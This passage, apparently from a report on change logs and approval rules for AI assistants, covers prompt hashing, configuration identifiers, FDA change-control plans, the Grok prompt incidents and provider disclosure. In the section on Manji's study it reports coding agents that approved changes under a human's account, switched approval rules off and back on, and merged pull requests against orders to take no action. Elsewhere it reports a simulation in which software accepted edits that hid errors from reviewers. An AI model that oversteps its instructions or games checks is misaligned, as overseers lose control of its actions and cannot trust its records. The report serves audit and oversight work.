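The hash should cover the text exactly as the model receives it, because formatting can affect how a model responds. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes software that, for this reason, standardises line endings, stray spaces and blank lines before converting an agent's instructions for different coding tools. A hash taken before such a step may not match the text that reaches the model. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting standard for social simulations that use language models, also treats the exact wording and layout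 of a persona prompt as affecting behaviour.

A hash can confirm that a text matches the original, but it can't be used to recover a lost text. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, stored hashes of its prompts and later used them to confirm prompts rebuilt from recovered templates. But the study had not archived the exact source code of every past run, so no single version of the code fully specifies all the runs.

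The log should therefore keep the full text of every prompt version, or link to a store that does. Keeping only the differences between versions makes entries short and readable, but rebuilding version 15 then requires every earlier difference to have survived. Full copies take up little space, since a hundred prompts as long as Anthropic's published ones would need less than two megabytes. Differences also leave out the unchanged lines, which an edit can contradict. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt inconsistent. In one, developers had added "Keep it short!" to a prompt that also asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short". Software can still show the differences between full copies whenever a reader wants them.

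A log can record changes to a retrieval corpus with one entry for each document or one for each version of the whole corpus. Suppose staff replace three of a corpus's 600 leaflets in a day. Three separate entries make it easy to trace one leaflet, but anyone who wants to know what the assistant could have quoted on a given day must combine every entry since the corpus began. A single entry can instead list the hashes of all 600 leaflets, and software can find the three replacements by comparing that list with the previous day's. The single entry is the better default. However, one stated reason may have to cover three unrelated edits, so a leaflet that affects the assistant's stance, such as one that gives an adviser's telephone number, should have its own line and reason.

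### The people who acted and agreed

The actor is the person or process that made the change, and the interface is the route they used. Ada, which sells AI agents for customer service, includes both in its *Audit log*, where the interface can be the dashboard, an automated connection to other software, or an import. The actor may be a named user or only an API key, the code that identifies a piece of software. If an API key made the change, the log-keeper also needs to know who controlled the key that day.

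Each entry needs separate fields for who made the change and who approved it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the EU's AI Act into questions for companies, asks how a company records who initiated and who approved a substantial modification, the exact time, the state of the system before and after, and the components altered. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, also requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity and the outcome of the decision.

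The authority field records the contract clause, role or specific approval that the actor relied on. When that authority is a contract, the field should cite the clause, because a general reference to "the contract" left NEDA and Cass arguing about what the contract allowed.

### The reason and the expected effect

Developers seldom write down why they changed a prompt. In version-control software, each saved change, or commit, comes with a short message from the developer. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 931 commits that changed prompts and found that only 204 of the messages mentioned the prompt. Of these, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts", which leaves 62, about 7 percent of the total, with any specific detail. The counts are approximate because a language model did the searching, and a company that has to explain changes to its client may do better than an open-source project.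 Still, a log that only copied these messages would have an empty or useless reason field most of the time.

People should record the reason for a change before releasing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards is not the same as preserving the original one. The same applies to an employee who tries to recall a colleague's reasons months later. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) presents a system for updating AI agents in credit checks that cannot deploy a change until it has written the record.

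The expected effect is a prediction about stance, and it helps a reader distinguish the aim of a change from its side effects. The bank's edit was meant to make answers shorter, but the added words could also affect when the assistant hands a customer to an adviser. The entry records the integrator's prediction that this will not change, which an empty field would not have done.

Alongside the tests that were run, the entry should list important behaviours that nobody tested. Akhtyamov simulated compliance checks on credit customers. After the rules changed, the system flagged too many harmless cases, and software proposed edits to correct this. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5 percent of the cleared ones, so they saw the false alarms but hardly any of the misses. In one set of runs, the software accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors, including 309 edits that increased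 the true number of errors. False alarms fell because the system was flagging fewer cases of every kind, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged.

In another set of runs, the software accepted an edit only if it clearly improved results on past cases and spoiled no more than 0.5 percent of previously correct answers. It accepted 144 edits, and none increased errors on cases left out of the test. The simulation did not include a language model, so it does not show how often real prompt edits cause hidden harm. But a team that measures reply length and never counts how often the assistant offers an adviser is in much the same position as the analysts.

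Many teams will have to enter "none" under tests. Tafreshipour and colleagues wanted to run prompts from before and after documented changes in 101 projects, but only 7 had suitable test cases or example inputs.

### Why comparing texts does not show which edits matter

A description of an edit's effect is useful even when the log keeps both versions of the prompt, because comparing them shows every altered word but not which alterations matter most. Madatha's software tries to rank alterations by how similar the two versions are. It divides the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. Adding five new words to a prompt of 200 distinct words gives 200/205, or 0.976. The software rates any score of 0.80 or higher as low risk, so it would not flag an addition the size of the bank's. Madatha says he has not validated these thresholds against changes in behaviour.

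*Silent Revision* examines the problem in documents that people read closely. Its author, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the safety frameworks in which twelve AI developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things:

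- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger for it
- who acts
- how strongly it binds, for example "will" or "may"
- what the developer discloses
- the consequence of a result

Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of each revision disclosed each material change. Eight of the pairs had such an account, and those pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of the changes and mentioned another 134 only in general terms, for example by naming a type of commitment without giving the direction of the change. The share of silent changes is therefore 30 percent if general mentions count as disclosure, and 64 percent if they don't.

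Anthropic publishes some of its revisions as a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu traced one that covered 61 commitments and found five material changes. The redline marked all five but did not distinguish them from rewording and other edits, so readers have to work out what each edit means. For two of the five, it also did not show whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

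A small edit can matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced the end of this phrase with "from historical rates", removing the only number, while DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. By contrast, renumbering a list of levels can alter many more lines without changing any obligation.

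The study supports itemised entries over long explanations. Across the eight pairs, accounts with more separate items tended to omit fewer changes (a rank correlation of −0.58), while word count had a weaker correlation (−0.24). Eight pairs are too few for a firm estimate. On the strict count, accounts omitted about 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones, but the gap almost disappears on the lenient count. Language models did much of the coding, and no person besides Zhu coded independently. Two further models agreed with him closely on which changes were material, but less well on whether the developer had announced them.

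An integrator could use Zhu's six questions as a checklist for the expected-effect field. Using them, the integrator would flag the bank's edit, because "resolve in chat where possible" may alter the trigger for involving an adviser. But the questions were meant for documents that bind people, and a model may also respond to wording changes that no lawyer would call material.

### Reach, duration and dependencies

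The surfaces field lists the products or channels that a change reaches. Anthropic reports that the three faults of spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API through which other companies call its models. A deployer that used only the API could have ruled out all three faults from this field alone.

A company often releases a change to a small share of users first to limit the damage if something goes wrong, so two versions are live at once. If the new version reaches a tenth of users in the first week and half in the second, the chance that a complaint involves it rises from roughly one in ten to one in two, other things being equal. The log therefore needs a dated record of each step and of the rule that assigns users to versions. The rule matters because the same person can get both versions in one day if the software assigns each conversation separately.

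Each step should have its own entry that refers back to the original one, because nobody should rewrite an entry after the event. The end of the effect should be recorded the same way. The bank's entry can only list it as "no end yet", and a later entry will have to record when the effect ends.

The rollback target is the version to restore if the change goes wrong. According to Akhtyamov, financial supervisors expect a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a rollback path. A prompt is easy to restore if the log holds its full text, but a hosted model may be impossible to restore if the provider has withdrawn the old snapshot. If so, the entry should note this before the release.

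The upstream entry identifies an earlier change that this one relies on. Anthropic wrote the length limit in Claude Code while preparing for Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction also reached users of two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the later test found the same drop for Opus 4.6 as for 4.7. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for. With a link to the entry for Opus 4.7, staff would have had reason to ask why users of other models were receiving the instruction, and would know to reconsider the limit whenever they replace the model.

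### The configuration identifier

Even a complete log is not enough to settle an individual complaint. Suppose a customer of the bank complains that the assistant never mentioned an adviser. The chat ran from 09:05 to 09:25 on 5 March, and the integrator released the new prompt at 09:10. The times alone do not show which version the customer had after 09:10. It was still version 14 if the software loads the prompt once per conversation, but the new version if the software reloads the prompt for every reply.

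A configuration identifier is a code attached to each conversation that identifies the exact set of components that produced it. Software lists the version of every component (the model, prompt, corpus, filters, tool permissions and settings) in a fixed order and computes a hash of the list, which becomes the code. It stores the list once and attaches the code to every conversation that used that configuration. Any new component version produces a new code, and two customers with the same code had the same recorded configuration. The list must leave out the user's name, the date and personal memories, or nearly every conversation would get its own code. If the configuration can change during a conversation, each reply needs a code.

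The identifier lets staff find the entries behind a conversation and the conversations an entry affected. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, gives examples of questions that depend on this link. An auditor asks which model processed a particular person's data on 15 March, and an engineer asks which prompt version made the answers worse.

The list behind the code must describe what actually ran. A model name may be an alias that the provider can point to a different snapshot. The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. *ODD+LLM* calls for a separate record for each model in the system, including any that classify messages or help to search documents. Each record covers the exact version, the provider's identifier for the software build, the date of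 access, the decoding settings and the numerical precision.

Even an accurate settings file may not match what the model received, because a backup route may have taken over or the software may have shortened a long document to fit. The safest identifier therefore uses the components of the request as sent. *AgentEvolver* (2026), a system that revises its own AI agents, saves the route, settings, messages and tool descriptions just before it sends each request.

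Two conversations can still have the same code but different models behind them if the provider alters the model without changing the model's reported name. Akhtyamov likewise says that his records let an auditor check each change to the configuration but do not guarantee that a hosted model will behave the same way twice.

The identifier also does not show what a different configuration would have done. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tried to judge two proposed safety gates for an AI agent from a log of 7,200 past runs. The log was not enough to judge either gate, because the gates let the agent try something else after a refusal, and the log contained no such attempts. The researchers reached the right decisions by rerunning only the blocked cases from saved states. To make comparisons like this, a log-keeper has to keep working copies of old configurations as well as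 descriptions of them.

### Two existing formats

Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that is the closest match to this schema in the research literature. It has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to a company's existing tools record events such as the end of a training run, a new deployment, a wider rollout or a change to the live settings. The storage layer keeps the events in order and makes alterations detectable. The third layer lets auditors search the record, check its integrity and export part of it.

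People contribute three further types of event. An approval authorises something such as a model version or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that the evaluation was complete. Each event records who made the decision, why, what it covers and on what conditions. Sectors can add their own rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

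Ada's log is much simpler. Each row has a time, an activity such as "Updated", the object affected, the actor and the interface.

| Information | Ojewale and colleagues | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Event type, with codes for the model, dataset and deployment | Named object, such as a playbook or a handoff to staff |
| Old and new versions | Version codes, for example for prompts and settings | No column |
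| Actor | Yes | User or API key |
| Approver and reason | Separate approval event | No column |
| Share of users | Separate rollout event | No column |
| Expected effect on stance | No dedicated field | No column |

In Ada's format, the bank's edit would appear as a row showing that a named person updated a named object on 5 March. That is enough to find the right person to ask, but the bank would have to record the wording, the reason and the approval somewhere else. Ada's list of objects includes knowledge sources and test cases but not the underlying language model. The page shows the last 30 days by default and exports at most 10,000 rows at a time, so someone investigating an old complaint must set the dates and may have to download the history in pieces.

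Ojewale and colleagues' design covers far more than Ada's log, but they have demonstrated it only with a small open-source program, while Ada's log is part of a commercial product. In their example, an imaginary bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail shows investigators which versions, settings and approvals were in force at the time, but they still have to read the conversation logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

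Approvals are logged separately from the edits they authorise, so each approval should cite the hash of the exact version approved. If an approval names only the deployment, and an integrator edits a bank's prompt three times in a week, nobody can tell which edit the bank approved. The expected effect of a change could go in the free-form details that every event carries, and a sector rule could make recording it compulsory.

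Companies will add fields like this as they learn from disputes, so the bank's entry includes a format number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* requires one in any such record. Without it, a reader who found no test results in an old entry could not tell whether nobody had run a test or the form had no field for the results.

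## Who may authorise a change and how the approval is recorded

The approver and clause cited in an entry mean little unless the companies agreed beforehand who may approve what. A change can rest on three kinds of authority. A standing right is a contract term that lets a company make a certain type of change without asking each time. A specific approval is a decision to allow one change, made before its release by someone entitled to make it. An emergency power lets someone make a change at once, provided another person reviews it afterwards.

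### Dividing authority along the chain

Contracts can divide these powers in many ways. The table is a proposed starting point for a chain in which the deployer is accountable to the users, as the bank is in the constructed example.

| Component | Standing right | Specific approval | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider releases new snapshots | Deployer agrees before its assistant moves to a new snapshot or fine-tune | Integrator returns to the last approved snapshot, if the provider still serves it |
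| Published policy | Provider revises its own policy | Deployer agrees to any change in the policy for its own assistant | None |
| System prompt | Integrator corrects errors and descriptions of tools | Deployer agrees to new wording on refusals, advice or referral to a person | Integrator restores the last approved version |
| Retrieval corpus | Deployer's content staff update documents from agreed sources | Deployer's head of service agrees to new sources and to changes in where users are told to seek help | Content staff withdraw a dangerous document |
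| Memory | Integrator repairs faults | Deployer agrees to any new use of past chats | Integrator switches memory off |
| Tool permissions | None | Deployer agrees to grant or withdraw a tool | Integrator suspends a tool that is doing harm |
| Escalation threshold | None | Deployer's head of service agrees to any change, up or down | Deployer's duty manager sends more conversations to staff |
| Classifiers and routing | Provider adjusts its own filters; integrator shares traffic among identical servers | Deployer agrees to a new filter or cut-off, or to the use of another model | Provider or integrator blocks a dangerous type of reply |
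| Decoding and precision | Provider chooses the number format | Deployer agrees to new default settings | Integrator restores the earlier settings |

The deployer cannot veto changes a provider makes to its own models. It can only choose which snapshot its assistant uses, and only if the provider offers a choice. The entry for a provider's change should therefore cite the provider's terms, and a separate entry should record the deployer's decision to adopt the new snapshot.

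No one has standing authority to change the escalation threshold, because setting it too high or too low can hurt someone. If a debt service sends too few customers to its advisers, some never get help, and if it sends too many, the most desperate wait longer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that US regulators see the same problem in medical software that determines when a patient needs more care.

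Most of the emergency powers only restore or withdraw something, which limits the harm a person can do in a hurry. Blocking a type of reply is riskier, because a filter written in an hour to stop advice on overdoses could also block replies that tell people where to get help.

### Ranges of change approved in advance

A standing right to make changes can be too vague, like the clause Cass relied on when it upgraded Tessa. But a deployer that has to approve every small edit may soon approve them without reading them. The deployer can avoid both problems by approving a range of changes in advance in the contract and setting tests that each change must pass.

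The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a well-developed system of this kind. The manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan for a device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Plans are optional. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what one should contain for a device that uses AI, and the FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

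- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, describes a hypothetical device that analyses images in real time and highlights tissue that may be cancerous, using an imaging drug. The device's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster if sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above a fixed level. The retrained model is 20 percent faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it and only has to document the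 change. The manufacturer later wants to use the device with a different dose of the drug. This change needs a new authorisation because the plan doesn't mention doses.

A change is therefore authorised only if the plan lists it and the manufacturer carries it out by the plan's methods and to its standards. A listed change that fails its tests is not authorised. The FDA calls a failure to follow the plan a deviation. A deviation generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

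A deployer could write similar terms for an assistant. It might let the integrator edit the system prompt for brevity and tone, provided that the assistant's rate of offering a human adviser doesn't fall by more than an agreed margin on a fixed set of test conversations. In the constructed example of the bank, the 5 March edit would not have qualified, because the integrator tested only the length of replies.

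When a contract limits how much an integrator may change an assistant's behaviour, the choice of baseline matters. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the device as it was before any of the planned changes. Suppose a contract allows an edit to lower the rate of some behaviour by at most two percentage points, and the rate starts at 60 percent. Comparing each version only with the previous one would allow ten edits to lower the rate to 40 percent, whereas comparing each with the original would keep it at 58 percent or above.

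The impact assessment also covers the combined effects of changes, which were the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o. An integrator with a list of permitted edits should test them together as well as individually.

Several of the FDA's administrative rules also suit an assistant. A device should have only one authorised version of its plan, and the letter of authorisation should give that version's title and number, so a change log's authority field can cite the exact text. A table should link each planned change to its tests. The webinar's presenters recommend a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and clear limits on any updates that the software makes automatically.

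This approach fits conversation less well than imaging. A manufacturer can count missed lesions, but the two parties to a contract would first have to agree on what counts as a cold reply. The FDA hasn't decided how far plans can cover generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that can change through their models, prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before each change, with predetermined plans as one possible mechanism. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is for discussion only and proposes no change of policy.

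### The Grok incidents

Elon Musk's company xAI has blamed Grok's system prompt for three incidents in 2025. It said nobody had authorised the changes that led to the first two.

In February, users of X noticed that Grok's instructions told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

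Babuschkin took the episode as evidence that the system was working, because users could read xAI's prompts. But this exposed the edit only after it was live. His account also implies that a single employee could rewrite the instructions of a public product. A release tool that required a second person's approval would have stopped the edit, regardless of where the employee had worked before.

By May xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, but someone circumvented it. On 14 May Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about other things. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, an "unauthorized modification"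 to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, made at about 3:15 AM PST, directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change violated xAI's internal policies.

This statement would fill the component, affected product and time fields of a log entry. The time is slightly uncertain because the statement gives it in standard time, but California is on daylight time in May. The change came at 10:15 UTC if xAI meant local time, or 11:15 UTC if it meant standard time.

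xAI did not disclose who made the change, the wording they added or how they got past the review. Nor did it say what happened to the staff involved. To "circumvent" a review could mean switching the check off, editing the live prompt by another route or borrowing a colleague's account, and each of these would need a different repair.

Grok's replies are no substitute for this information. Engadget reported that when CNBC asked Grok whether it had been specifically programmed to promote the claims, it answered no. After xAI published its statement, Grok's replies on X attributed the change to "some rogue employee". A language model has no record of who edited its prompt, so investigators should not treat either answer as evidence.

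xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not edit a prompt without review. And it would set up a team to respond at any hour to problems that automated systems missed.

Outsiders can check only the promise about publication, and two months later the published record proved incomplete. In July Grok produced antisemitic replies, and the explanation given afterwards was a system prompt that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. He called xAI's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

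The record seems to have improved later that year. In November, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published an assessment of how openly companies share their system prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) says that xAI regularly releases the full prompts for its Grok products. It lists prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI inserts when other companies use its models. It found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta. But a company can publish regularly and still leave out a prompt, as xAI did before July. There seems to be no published assessment from 2026, and only xAI could compare the repository with every prompt it has run.

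### Approvals that a coding agent submitted

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company where every change passed a compulsory review and each approval was recorded, yet the record could not show who had made the decision. Such a review looks like the obvious remedy for what went wrong at xAI, but it may not be enough.

Adam Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. He and two other engineers keep their code on GitHub. To change it, a developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review. Once someone approves it, the developer or a colleague merges it into the main version. Bashi required a passing automated test and approval from an account other than the author's. It planned to use the approvals as evidence in an upcoming audit under SOC 2, a US standard for how service companies control their systems.

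Coding agents, language models that write and run code by themselves, did much of the work. Manji ran many agent sessions at once, and they mostly acted through his GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals under his name, while another handled the merges.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that Bashi merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji searched the saved transcripts of his agent sessions for commands that approved or merged a change, and matched each command to the next event GitHub recorded. He checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one error.

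The review rule stayed on from 3 October. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 changes that entered the main version after that date passed it. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. For the other 71, or 27 percent, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of these 71 cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's code.

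The 27 percent includes changes that Manji decided on himself, leaving a session only to pass on his decision. In other cases he let a session decide, after telling it to review the change adversarially. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided any of the 71. People may also have had help examining the other 192. One engineer reported that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, after which the engineer checked their findings and decided.

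Several people or programs can use the same account, so a log should record three things separately: the account that submitted an approval, the person or session using it, and the person who decided. If an agent can fill in the last field itself, that field is not independent evidence of who decided. Manji recommends that people approve changes through an identity that no agent holds, which is also a first step towards replacing logged confirmations with verifiable grants of authority.

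He would also give each agent its own account. On GitHub, an account that can open a pull request can also submit reviews, so the rule that counts approvals must accept only those from a list of people. These remedies are mostly untested, since Bashi had only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist for other teams in place during the study.

Manji had an unusually strong personal stake in the results. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers he surveyed. Claude, the AI system behind the agents, helped with the analysis and writing, although Manji says he checked every figure. The transcripts are private because of client confidentiality, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The uninterrupted period lasted only two weeks. The 27 percent figure describes one firm's workflow, and applying it to other companies would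 be a mistake.

However, one case is enough to establish the point about accounts, and this one is unflattering to the person reporting it. The study covers software changes in general, not system prompts specifically, but a company that keeps its prompts in the same kind of repository would get the same kind of record. Approval by software may also become more common. Manji notes that since September 2026 GitHub has let its own AI reviewer submit approvals that count towards the required number.

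### Checking whether an approval covers a change

Manji did not assume that GitHub had enforced the rule. He recomputed the result for every merge from the stored records, using a short procedure that other companies could copy:

1. Find the exact version that someone merged.
2. Look for an approval of that version, from an account other than the author's, that came before the merge and that the reviewer had not replaced or lost.
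3. Find the latest run of the required test on that version that started before the merge.
4. Pass the merge only if the approval exists and the test had finished successfully by then.

The calculation took about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could run it every night. Before 28 September, when administrators could still merge without approval, 103 of 391 merges passed. The test had succeeded for 379 of the 391, so most of the failures lacked a valid approval. In the next five days 41 of 59 merges passed, and after that 267 of 273. The failures show several ways a change can go ahead without a valid approval.

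If a developer adds to a pull request after the review, the approval refers to a version that will not be released. GitHub cancelled 106 of Bashi's approvals for this reason from 28 September onwards, but only where the company had switched protection on. On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds on unprotected working copies. Each merge altered the next pull request, so six went through on approvals of earlier versions, and their tests started 8 to 11 minutes too late. No harm followed, since the tests passed and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main version. The agent had not broken any rule, because the rule did not cover working copies.

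Before releasing a system prompt, the release tool can compare the prompt's hash with the one in the approval and stop the release if they differ. If several companies contribute to the prompt, the approval should cover the assembled text, because separately approved paragraphs can contradict each other.

A hash check will not reveal that a change was approved only for a narrower purpose. One of Bashi's engineers approved two changes "with one precondition", the repair of a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the repair. In the constructed bank example, it is similarly debatable whether approving shorter answers covers any effect on access to an adviser. Conditions therefore belong in a request for changes, which holds up the release until someone meets them, and the purpose belongs in the approval, next to the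 hash.

Someone may also switch the rule off. On 25 September an agent session extended Bashi's rule to administrators at 12:59. Another session removed it at 14:03, and nine changes went in before that session restored it at 16:19. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and put the setting back ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the settings that evening would have seen nothing wrong, because GitHub's settings page shows only their current state. A persona change log therefore needs an entry each time someone alters the approval rules, even though this doesn't affect what the assistant writes.

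Agents shared Manji's account, which could both approve changes and administer the rules, so any agent that used it could do both. Every rule change in the transcripts came from an agent session. Written instructions offered little protection. On 19 August, a session merged two pull requests despite explicit orders to research and take no action. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for the agents, but 35 of them had no mechanism to enforce them. An authority table that exists only in a contract will be just as weak, so the access rights in each company's software have to match it.

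Finally, the record of the check can be wrong. On 1 October a script read a summary of test results instead of the required test, so Bashi's change log recorded four changes as passing when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested. Recomputing the results from GitHub's records exposed the error, so the procedure is worth running even when the log looks complete.

### Emergency changes

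Some changes cannot wait for an approver. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to curb its flattery, and xAI's promised response team would need a similar power to deal with incidents overnight. Such an edit closely resembles the one xAI called unauthorised, because both change a live prompt without prior approval. An emergency procedure therefore has to let reviewers tell the two apart afterwards.

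In Bashi's case, the company was making urgent security repairs from 30 September under a recorded emergency change. A script removed the approval rule for administrators before each merge and restored it right after. Including the single merge of 29 September, 17 changes reached the main version or the live product that week without the required evidence. Thirteen were approved later and four never were. Manji expects an auditor to treat these two groups differently, because SOC 2 provides for emergency changes and later approval can satisfy it if the company followed a recorded procedure.

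The person who declares an emergency should open an entry that states the reason, the components covered and when the emergency power expires. Each change made under that power then gets its own entry, which refers back to the declaration. Repairs tend to lead to further repairs, so without an expiry time a team could work without approval for weeks.

When a change is reviewed after it is made, the reviewer should be someone who did not make it, and the log should show when the approval was given. If the log gives only the approver's name, it would look as if the change had been approved beforehand. The reviewer also needs to be free to amend or reverse the change.

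The contract should specify what happens if nobody reviews the change by the deadline. Automatic reversal is simple and gives everyone a reason to review on time, and it suits an edit to tone or length. It would be dangerous for a filter added to stop harmful medical advice, because the advice would return when the deadline passed. An overdue review of that kind of change should go to a named senior person at the deployer, and the change should stay in place until that person decides.

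## Recording changes made by the model provider

Approval rules and review deadlines work only for changes that somebody reports. A provider can alter a hosted model without telling the deployer, and the deployer's release tool will not record the change because it wasn't released through that tool. In the constructed bank example, entry 0198 records the model snapshot in use, but the bank and its integrator have only the provider's description of it.

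Even when a provider announces a change, it can be hard to tell when the change reaches other products that use its model. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), it was unclear when the ChatGPT feature in Apple Intelligence, the AI tools on Apple's devices, would switch to the new model. Anyone investigating a complaint about that feature would need the date of the switch.

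### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard of August 2026 measures how much an outsider can find out. They assessed nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions, such as whether a customer can fix the exact version. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8), but Cohere had the highest percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The totals combine different kinds of questions, so the counts for single practices are more useful to a log-keeper.

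| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 4 of 9 or 3 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Offers its changelog in a form that software can read | 2 of 9 |
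| Lets an outsider match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

One row has two figures because the paper's text says four of nine, while the score printed beside it is three of nine.

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. A customer who recorded only the model name would have had a single log entry for the whole period, but could have logged each release by reading DeepSeek's release notes.

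No provider lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not match those names to the snapshots. Anthropic comes closest, since its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, but some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. When an API returns a dated name, the customer has to trust the provider that the name is right.

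One author did all the scoring for the scorecard. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The scores also cover only what companies publish, and a provider may tell its paying customers more.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, companies that serve models other companies trained. Six met three of the four criteria. Only Together AI publishes the number format it uses for each model. Replicate names each version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, which shows that a service can offer fixed versions.

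### Pinning a version and arranging notice

A deployer, or an integrator acting for it, can narrow the gap in four steps:

1. Pin a snapshot wherever the provider offers one.
2. Write a duty to give notice of changes into the contract.
3. Subscribe to the release notes of the provider and any host, and log every item that affects the assistant.
4. Probe the model every day for changes that nobody announced.

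A deployer pins a snapshot by requesting one fixed version by name, so that users do not get the provider's next release until the deployer switches to it. The form of a name does not show whether the version is fixed. Anthropic's identifiers, for example, have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but each one refers to a single snapshot. Someone therefore has to check the documentation and log what the provider promises.

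Pinned snapshots also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. The entry should therefore record the model, its host and the retirement date. Some hosts automatically redirect requests for old models to newer ones instead of refusing them, as Groq does with older Llama models. The assistant's software should compare the model name in every reply with the expected one and raise an alert if they differ.

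A deployer that pins an old snapshot goes without the provider's repairs. Pinning keeps only the model constant, so the notice clause should list the other components it covers, including classifiers, routing and number formats. The clause should require notice before a planned change and soon after an urgent one.

Subscribing to release notes is simple for the two providers with a machine-readable changelog. For the others, software can save a copy of the release notes page each day and show staff what is new. These copies also preserve the original text if a provider later edits its notes.

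### Log-probability tracking

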